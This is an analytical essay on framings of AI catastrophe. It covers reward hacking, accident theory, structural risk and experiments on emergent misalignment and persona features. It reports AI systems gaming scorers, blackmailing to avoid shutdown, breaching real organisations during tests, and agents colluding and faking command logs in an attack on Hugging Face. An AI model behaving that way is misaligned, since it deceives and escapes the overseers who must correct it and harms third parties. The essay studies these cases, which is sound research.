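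One of Hanson's readers answered that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but fear AI because it could do to people what people have done to less intelligent species. Another pointed out that all humans die in the AI scenario, a difference Hanson had not emphasized. In a note added to the post, Hanson asked people who think AI is the greater danger how sure they are that rapidly changing human descendants wouldn't kill the older generations too.

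Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* gives the fullest reply. He says that Yudkowsky and others like him don't object to silicon, and would care about the welfare of an AI that could be happy. He also argues that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you are right, not bigoted, to worry when he gains power. Hanson's case therefore depends on showing that AIs are no more likely than future people to kill us or waste the future. Hanson argues that companies will design AIs to fit into human jobs and that laws will restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds both reasons under-argued, because a system can do a human job without human values, and laws may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

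Carlsmith has more sympathy for Hanson's point about human descendants. If their values will drift until their world seems worthless to us, the natural conclusion is that we should try to steer them, and this makes Carlsmith uncomfortable. He thinks we should feel the same discomfort about AI, where people talk much more freely about controlling another mind's values.

Even if much of what Hanson says about prejudice is true, people who are frightened of AI could still be right about the danger. His charge applies to people who treat strangeness as proof of hostility. Bostrom instead argues from the strangeness of artificial minds that they could kill us without being hostile.

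One reader of Carlsmith's essay, drawing on Hanson, argues that AIs would not necessarily unite against humanity. Clever people could presumably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs plotting a takeover would face the same problem, since any AI they recruited might expose the plot. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side, and that without them the result would look much the same to us. Still, the first reader is right that many stories of AI takeover assume "the AIs" will act together. A story that pits all machines against all people begins to resemble a war between two camps, even if neither camp is evil.

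### Wanting it built

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another of the book's online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after taking the time to understand it much better. They describe themselves as lovers of technology who would be horrified if people created thinking, feeling machines and then enslaved them. They insist they aren't writing a tribal "AIs bad, humans good" screed.

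Yudkowsky and Soares are answering people who wouldn't mind AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding its successes), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, given that humans also succeeded earlier forms of life. According to *The New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI we would get by rushing might not be conscious, and probably wouldn't fill the universe with flourishing minds even if it were. In Soares's parable, an AI burns every living thing for fuel, including the children of distant aliens, and uses the energy to stage endless puppet shows with nobody left to watch them. Yudkowsky and Soares mourn those aliens, and the happy machines that might have existed, as well as humanity, so their argument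 doesn't depend on putting humans first.

This fits badly with the idea that Yudkowsky and Soares consider AI evil in essence. No reader of Revelation hopes that a few more decades of careful research could make the Beast safe. A defender of the good-against-evil reading could point out that in Christian teaching Satan isn't evil in essence either, since God created him as a good angel and he fell by his own choice. That is fair, but it means Satan's evil comes from his choice, and the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe never chooses to turn against anyone. It pursues whatever goals its training happened to give it, which its makers didn't intend.

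## The view that AI catastrophe would be an engineering failure

An AI that pursues goals its makers never intended is, to them, a defective product. People who hold the engineering-failure view see AI catastrophe as an accident of design, testing, operation or organisation, and they look for its causes as investigators do after a plane crash.

### The robot that closes its eyes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave this view its best-known form in machine learning. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Amodei, Olah and their colleagues thought talk of superintelligence often made the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used an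 imaginary office-cleaning robot as their main example.

One of the five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for every minute it sees no mess, and cleaning the office takes 20 minutes. In an hour it can earn 40 points by cleaning or 60 by closing its eyes. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can earn more by making new messes. If they reward it for using bleach, because heavy bleach use usually goes with a clean office, it can pour bleach down the drain. Each measure tracks cleanliness only until the system works to raise it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

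The robot in this example works properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, whether the system did its task badly or too effectively.

In 2016 the examples of reward hacking came largely from video games, simulations and online advertising. By 2025 it was common in some tests of commercial language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that, and disabled a step the scorer needed to time it correctly. METR's August 2026 report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed to be trying mainly to understand how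 a test's scorer worked. Engineers still can't reliably prevent reward hacking, and the systems that do it can now cause much more damage than in 2016.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed, because a light on their panel showed that the signal to close it had been sent. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

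In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow blames two properties of the plant more than the operators. It had complex interactions, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways nobody had planned for or could see at the time. It was also tightly coupled, so each event led quickly to the next and left little time to step in. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

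AI agents seem to be acquiring both properties. Nobody wrote the rules inside a language model line by line, and companies now connect models to email, software and other models. Agents can act faster than a person can follow, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) reaches a conclusion like Perrow's. He expects that damaging incidents may become a lasting part of a world that relies on AI, and that countries will need to be able to absorb them.

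But Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers, where crews handle complex and tightly coupled operations with few disasters. His theory also gives little basis for predicting how severe an accident will be. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, and a "normal" accident with AI might ruin a company without threatening humanity. Anyone who uses Perrow's theory to predict a catastrophe needs a further reason to think that the damage would spread and that people could not recover.

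In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control and argues that accidents can happen even when no part is broken. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, probably crashed because its software registered a brief false signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements, but there was no enforced rule that the engines must keep running until the probe had landed.

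Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint. Operators, managers, companies and regulators each have to enforce constraints on the level below them, which requires authority, an accurate picture of what is happening there, and feedback when it changes. An accident shows that a constraint was missing or that somebody failed to enforce one. One constraint on an AI agent might be that it can't spend money without a person's approval. An investigator would ask who was responsible for that limit, what they believed the agent could do, and how they would have found out that they were wrong.

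Research on AI and past disasters suggests that companies neglect this kind of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) separates accidents from hazards, the conditions that can lead to them, and argues that AI developers pay too little attention to designing hazards out of a system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for NASA's habit of accepting damage to the space shuttle's seals because earlier flights had survived it. The paper argues that an AI company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens inside those processes.

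### Tests that reached real organisations

Anadolu Agency reported a failure of this kind in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Two Claude models and an unreleased internal one had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic blamed how the tests were configured. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real organisations during misconfigured tests.

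These incidents fit the 2016 definition of an accident. The designers wanted the models to attack practice targets, but the models attacked somebody else. Perrow would probably notice that the tests companies run to make AI safer had become a source of danger.

In Leveson's terms, "misconfigured" is only the beginning of an explanation. The constraint was that a model under test must not reach outside systems. A wrong setting explains how that constraint was broken, but not why one wrong setting was enough or who should have noticed. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, more than three months after the earliest could have begun, so an investigator would want to know what feedback the company had and how quickly it worked. The configuration also can't explain everything the models did once they had access. A model that recognised a real company and carried on would have a different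 fault from one that thought the company was part of the exercise, and would need a different repair.

### Harm without a faulty part

Many writers on AI divide its dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person does harm with it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this leaves out structural risks, where technology can change incentives so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They mention the argument that European railways helped to bring about the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

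Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit, and a better vision system would not have removed either pressure.

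Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) revises the scheme. He treats structure more as an underlying cause of most accidents and misuse than as a separate class of danger, and he sorts its effects into three categories by where they begin. Some begin with an existing pressure, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others begin with the technology, as when social media algorithms change how people think and vote. The rest are feedback loops, as when rival armies distrust each other's autonomous weapons and therefore build faster ones. Kilian admits that it is often hard to say which came first. His version explains cases like Uber's better, but if nearly every risk has structural causes, calling a risk structural is no longer very informative.

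Kilian also gives an example of how easily an engineering problem becomes a story about a rebel machine. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone, trained to destroy missile sites, attacked its own operator because he kept interfering with its objective. News reports about rogue military AI followed. The simulation was only a hypothetical thought experiment, according to a correction the next day. Even in the thought experiment, the drone attacked because its objective was badly chosen, not out of malice.

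Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a catastrophe could happen without a rogue drone. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to sell to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits can use them to influence laws and public opinion. Each change makes the others harder to reverse.

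In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, and humanity could die out. Nobody has to plan either outcome, since a firm may hand its decisions to AI only to stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system obey its designers would not be enough to stop the process. The scenario fails the second part of the four-part test because it has no adversary that wills evil.

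Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that would slow the decline, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as likely. It is weaker against the claim that the danger exists, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken the usual means of resistance. A strike, for example, achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers. But people could resist while those means still work, and the scenario gives them many years to notice what they are losing.

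### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also explain the dangers without an adversary, but are much less alarmed. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful technology that people can govern much as they have governed others. They expect companies to prevent most accidents because unreliable products lose money, and regulation to fill the gaps. Their evidence includes self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the safety leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was about to close. They compare AI accidents to those of nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because countries raced to build the weapons but not power stations. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

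Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They don't think a company would give great power to a machine that takes its orders too literally, like the paperclip maximiser. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it gains power, but they regard such deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

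Events since then give the essay's argument mixed support. Developers found reward hacking during tests, as the essay predicts. But they released models that still did it, so bad behaviour does not always lead to shutdown and redesign. In the 2026 break-ins, the tests gave models access to the outside world, although testing is when mistakes are supposed to do little harm. On the other hand, the companies discovered the breaches and civilization was never in danger, which is roughly how a normal technology would fail.

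Uber's crash supports both this essay and the structural view. Competition led engineers to switch off the brake, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress. The company later suffered for its poor safety record, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, but only after a woman had died. Learning from accidents in this way may be tolerable for an industry when each one is small, but it fails if the first serious accident is too large to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company might "take down civilization with it". They answer that nobody should allow so much power to gather in one place, and that defending against superintelligence would require concentrating power, because humanity would have to unite "against a common enemy, so to speak". Their worry resembles Thiel's fear of a world state, though it doesn't involve the Antichrist.

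### Probes, reactors and hostile inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that optimism, but they also argue from engineering. In chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare making a superintelligence safe to three kinds of work that engineers find especially hard.

Space probes are hard to get right because nobody can repair one after launch. The book describes a similar divide between an AI that is still too weak to overpower people and one that is strong enough to do so. Engineers can do all their testing before the AI becomes that strong, but their methods have to work afterward, in conditions that no test has fully reproduced.

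Nuclear reactors are hard to control because the chain reaction feeds itself and can speed up faster than people can respond. Operators can control one only because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, appear after a delay. If the reaction grows enough to keep going without them, its power can multiply within a fraction of a second, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986. An AI that helped to improve its own successors might leave a similarly narrow margin for control.

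Computer security is difficult because attackers look for strange inputs that nobody thought to test. A program can handle millions of ordinary requests correctly and still let an attacker take control through a single unusual one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to put the same kind of pressure on its safeguards.

The indifference framing describes what a misaligned AI would be like, and the engineering framing describes how people would come to build one, so the same person can easily hold both. Amodei and colleagues write that the objective of a robot rewarded only for moving a box "implicitly expresses indifference" to everything else in the room, including a vase in its way. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) likewise attributes such side effects to "accident or indifference". A superintelligence that killed people for their atoms would be as indifferent to them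 as the robot is to the vase.

The two framings differ in how much they cover. If a weak AI shut down a hospital's power by mistake, that would be an engineering failure in which the AI's goals hardly mattered. Gradual disempowerment could happen even with obedient machines. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether engineers will be able to learn from their failures, since most engineering became safe through many accidents that people survived and studied.

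### Does "accident" excuse too much?

In 2001 the British medical journal *BMJ* announced that it would stop calling injuries "accidents", because readers take the word to mean something unpredictable, while most injuries are predictable and preventable. The same objection applies to AI when a company releases a system it knows to be dangerous and the system does harm. Calling that harm an "accident" suggests it was bad luck, although it resulted from the company's decision.

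*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that accidents occur "despite developers having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". Its example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which killed seven people and which it blames on a missing seal. The seal was in place, but cold weather had stiffened it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the rocket had advised against going ahead, but their managers accepted the risk and overruled them.

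A defender of the engineering view can answer that the 2016 definition concerns only what designers wanted, not whether they were careful or foresaw the harm. Nobody at NASA wanted the shuttle to explode, but the people who approved the launch were still responsible. The law similarly punishes recklessness less severely than murder but does not excuse it. Investigators also have a practical reason to put blame aside at first. If they stop once they find a guilty engineer, they may never learn why another engineer would probably have made the same choice.

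This answer saves the definition, but the objection still applies to a lot of ordinary usage. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* says that organisations drift into failure "not through negligence or malice". This is right about malice but understates the negligence, since people inside an organisation often see the drift and object to it. Calling an AI catastrophe an accident would rule out a villain who wanted it, but some of the people involved could still be at fault.

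### When the failing part makes plans

Much ordinary failure analysis assumes that faults are random, or at least that they don't depend on whether anyone is looking for them. A bolt, for example, is no more likely to break after the inspector has left. This assumption may not hold for a system that can predict what its inspectors will do.

Suppose three independent safety checks each miss 1% of harmful actions, so that together they miss one in a million. If a system could take a billion different harmful actions, about a thousand of them would get past all three checks. A random fault will almost never produce one of those thousand, but a system that searches for gaps in the checks needs to find only one.

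Some safety researchers therefore classify such systems separately from accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes, in which an AI does harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it does something it knows its developer didn't intend. The paper attributes mistakes to the complexity of the real world and explains misalignment with the words "The AI is an adversary". Amodei and colleagues still count a misaligned machine as an accident, because they look at it from the designer's side. The two classifications are compatible, because a designer's mistake can produce a machine that works against its operator.

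An adversary in DeepMind's sense can plan and has goals that conflict with its developer's, but it need not hate anyone. Amodei and colleagues described part of this problem in 2016, when they wrote that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function. They suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that would set off an alarm if the system exploited them, but warned that a capable system might recognise and avoid them.

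Engineers have two good replies to this objection. First, some of their methods, such as those used in computer security, already allow for an intelligent opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI developers to borrow the security rule of least privilege, under which a system gets access only to what its task requires. An agent with no way to move money can't steal any, however clever its plan. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can look inside an AI, which they can't do with a human attacker. Second, Leveson's theory doesn't depend on random faults. A constraint on what a system may do has to hold whether the system would break it by mistake or on purpose.

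These replies show that engineering methods can still apply to an AI that plans, but it is much less certain that they would work on a system that plans better than its engineers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that conventional software safety depends on people explicitly programming the system's control structure, which nobody has done for a neural network. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their view that control would be enough without alignment. Least privilege also protects people only while somebody maintains the limits. In 2026, a misconfigured test was enough to give models access to organisations that nobody had meant them to reach.

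## Whether AI systems show anything like malice

Arguments about what a dangerous AI would want long had to rely on imagined machines, but since 2025 researchers have tested some of the claims on real language models. Their results are easy to misread because an AI can do harm in several ways. It may do harm as a by-product, like the robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. It may lie or make threats because these help it reach a goal, as the paperclip machine would. It is malicious only if it harms people because it wants them to suffer. A language model can also write that it hates people, but it learned to write from human text and might produce such a sentence without wanting anything.

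### From insecure code to enslaved humans

The strongest evidence of professed malice came from an experiment with computer code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with programs that contained security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, in more than 80% of cases according to MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026), an Italian report on the study. More surprisingly, its answers to questions unrelated to programming included praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AI should enslave humans.

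A Romanian report, Mediafax's *Tulburător*, gives more examples. The model suggested that a woman fed up with her husband could hire a killer. When asked about its wishes, it said it would like to kill people who were dangerous to it. The original GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 0% of these tests, the retrained version in 20%, and a retrained version of the newer GPT-4.1 in about 50%. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

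*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons that help explain the effect. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented the code as educational. So the security holes alone were not enough to change the model. It may have picked up what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote the code. Someone who slips security holes into an unsuspecting user's program probably means harm, unlike a teacher who shows them to a class.

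The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Betley told the press that more capable models generalise better, and that emergent misalignment is the dark side of this ability. Josep Curto, an academic in Barcelona who was not involved, said that small models hardly change. That seems too strong, because Turner and others later found models with only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and almost always wrote coherently.

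MeteoWeb reports that the harmful answers became much more common when the researchers asked for them in formats that resemble code. This fits badly with the idea that the model has come to hate people, because a person who hated humanity would presumably hate it in any format.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Copies trained on incorrect answers in any of the subjects became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. For instance, a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance put robbing a bank first in a list of ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a different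 model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them.

These experiments help settle a dispute about the cause. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the problem to narrow training that "erodes safety alignment", which suggests that safety training had hidden something bad that was there all along. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general misalignment before the bad training, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing the safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

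Wang and colleagues' misalignment rates include answers that show malicious intent to harm or control people and answers that promote illegal or unethical acts. Of their 44 test questions, ten are about health, five are about power and only three are about opinions of humans. A model can therefore score badly by giving dangerous advice about a hangover, without expressing any view of humanity. The models trained on insecure code produced answers mentioning a desire for control more often than the other models, which mostly gave users harmful advice.

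### The villain as a learned character

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each with its own direction in the model's internal space. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each of these in turn in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers got worse, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

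The researchers named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a character they describe as comically evil. When they weakened it in the badly trained models, much of the misalignment disappeared. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction. The evil in these models therefore seems to come largely from fiction and insults, and some of it is probably an imitation of jokes.

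A persona is a stable character that a model adopts in its answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including some nasty ones. Training the model on bad answers makes it more likely to adopt a nasty persona, because such a character would give bad answers. The model then also shows that persona's other habits. Some of the models that reason in writing before they answer named the persona they had adopted, such as a "bad boy persona".

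The same mechanism can work without malice. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay, describes a follow-up in which some of Betley's co-authors trained a model on nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to behave like a nineteenth-century person in other ways, and its answers included the claim that a woman's proper place is in the home. It had generalized from narrow training to a whole character, much as GPT-4o had done with the insecure code.

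In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related result using what they called persona vectors. They compared a model's internal activity when it played an evil assistant and when it played a decent one, and treated the difference as a direction for evil. Pushing the model in that direction made its answers crueller. In a method they likened to a vaccine, they also pushed a model in that direction while training it on bad data, then stopped after training. This left it less evil than the same training without the push.

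These characters are easy to remove as well as to create. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had turned hostile on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of correct answers about health brought it down to 0.5%. A settled hatred of humanity would probably not disappear after so little training on code or health. But they also found that the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. A model may therefore be closer to turning hostile than its answers show.

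According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and others speculated that emergent misalignment was good news. If a model that learns one bad habit becomes bad in general, then a model that learns a few good habits might become good in general, without being taught every case. This suggests that language models have absorbed human ideas of both good and bad people and that a little training can push them towards either, which would be strange for a power that wills evil.

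### Stories about evil machines

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that learning to predict text teaches a language model to imitate whoever might have written it. Developers then train the model to play one character, usually a friendly assistant, but it can slip out of that character. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot found that they could get it to call itself SupremacyAGI by using that name in a question and complaining about having to worship it. It demanded that one user kneel, and threatened torture and death. The question had described a tyrannical machine, and the chatbot continued in that role.

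If a single question can do this, training on many stories about evil machines might do it more permanently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added many invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

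They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude had written the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

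| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its choices. The evidence that evil-AI stories in particular do harm is weaker. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped more, but the filter removed general discussion as well as stories about evil AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the stories. Adding good examples made by far the largest difference.

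Tice and colleagues also gave all four models further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. Some other ways of adding the bad text did lasting damage.

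Tice and colleagues designed the bad actions in this test to be useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. A model that chooses them is either willing to deceive people as a means to an end or predicts that an AI would be. The test therefore doesn't measure whether stories make a model cruel.

The best-known case of a model behaving like a machine in a story is a blackmail test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, described in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In an invented scenario, the model learned that it was about to be taken offline and that an executive was having an affair, and it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. The threat was cruel, but the model made it to avoid being switched off, so it is better evidence of a willingness to harm people as a means to an end than of malice.

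In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail behavior was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, made this sound like a complete explanation.

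In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account, in which the company's own training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, so it had hardly any practice in behaving well when it could take actions by itself, such as sending emails. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, which it had most likely learned from science fiction. As evidence, they report that in a related test Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, as if the good character it had learned belonged to the name "Claude".

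They also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour but doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail. Training without stories about AI also worked. Averaged over three similar tests, training on examples in which an assistant resisted temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on chats in which Claude advised people on their own moral dilemmas worked about as well with far less text. Most likely, poor training left gaps in what the models had learned about how to behave, and stories about AI helped to fill them.

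Even a filter that removed every villain might not prevent hostile answers. Betley's team got the same hostile answers from a model trained only on sequences of numbers that another AI had produced under instructions to be evil. Hughes (2026) similarly reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that one model can pick up violent tendencies from another model's text that never mentions violence. Scientists don't yet understand how this happens.

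### Amodei's disordered characters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble from AI models' humanlike personas more than from a machine that pursues one goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticizes the argument that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that the AI would have a single narrow goal and pursue it consistently. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated psychologically, with a wide range of personas from their training text.

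He then lists ways such a mind could go wrong. It might read so many stories about rebellious machines that it expects itself to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to be exterminated for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game and must defeat everyone else. It might develop a personality that people would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. It might also seek power because of its personality, in the way that some people enjoy being "evil masterminds" more than achieving what such masterminds want.

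Some of the dangerous AIs Amodei describes are closer to the traditional devil than anything in Yudkowsky's scenarios, although Amodei dislikes what he calls "quasi-religious" ways of thinking about AI risk. An AI that enjoyed the role of evil mastermind would have at least a taste for wickedness, unlike a paperclip machine. An AI that wanted to punish humanity for its treatment of animals would be acting as a judge. Amodei offers these as possibilities and thinks catastrophe can probably be avoided.

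In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a position that serious pessimists don't hold. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the paperclip example uses one goal only to simplify the explanation. A superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would still want power to get them, and would be just as dangerous. This answers the objection about a single goal well, but it still assumes that the AI would pursue its hundred goals consistently, which it may not do if it has the kind of unstable character Amodei describes. Mowshowitz expects such complications to disappear as AI systems become more capable, because he thinks they are mostly a way of coping with limited ability.

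Today's models fit Amodei's description better than Zvi's. GPT-4o changed from helpful assistant to villain after 6,000 examples and could change back after 120. But these experiments can't show what a much more capable system would be like. Such a system might have the consistent character that today's models lack, and that character might be good, bad or unlike any human's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

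The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability rather than a planned experiment on motives. Some of the agents, which are models that can take actions by themselves, broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

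Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden item of data as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Within hours, agents found a way to work out the hidden data without completing the task. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so most of the attackers went looking for information about the scorer to find ways of deceiving it.

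The agents' secrecy could suggest malice. Some agents learned to make the records of their work show one command while they ran another, and METR found such false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also quotes an agent that refused to take part and called the activity malicious. But computer-security specialists call any software that does unauthorised things malicious, without implying hatred. Malice also can't explain why the agents spent days studying a scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive human beings.

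Indifference explains the choice of victim better than malice does. Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents, but it might have had information they wanted, much as people have atoms that the paperclip machine would take. Agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

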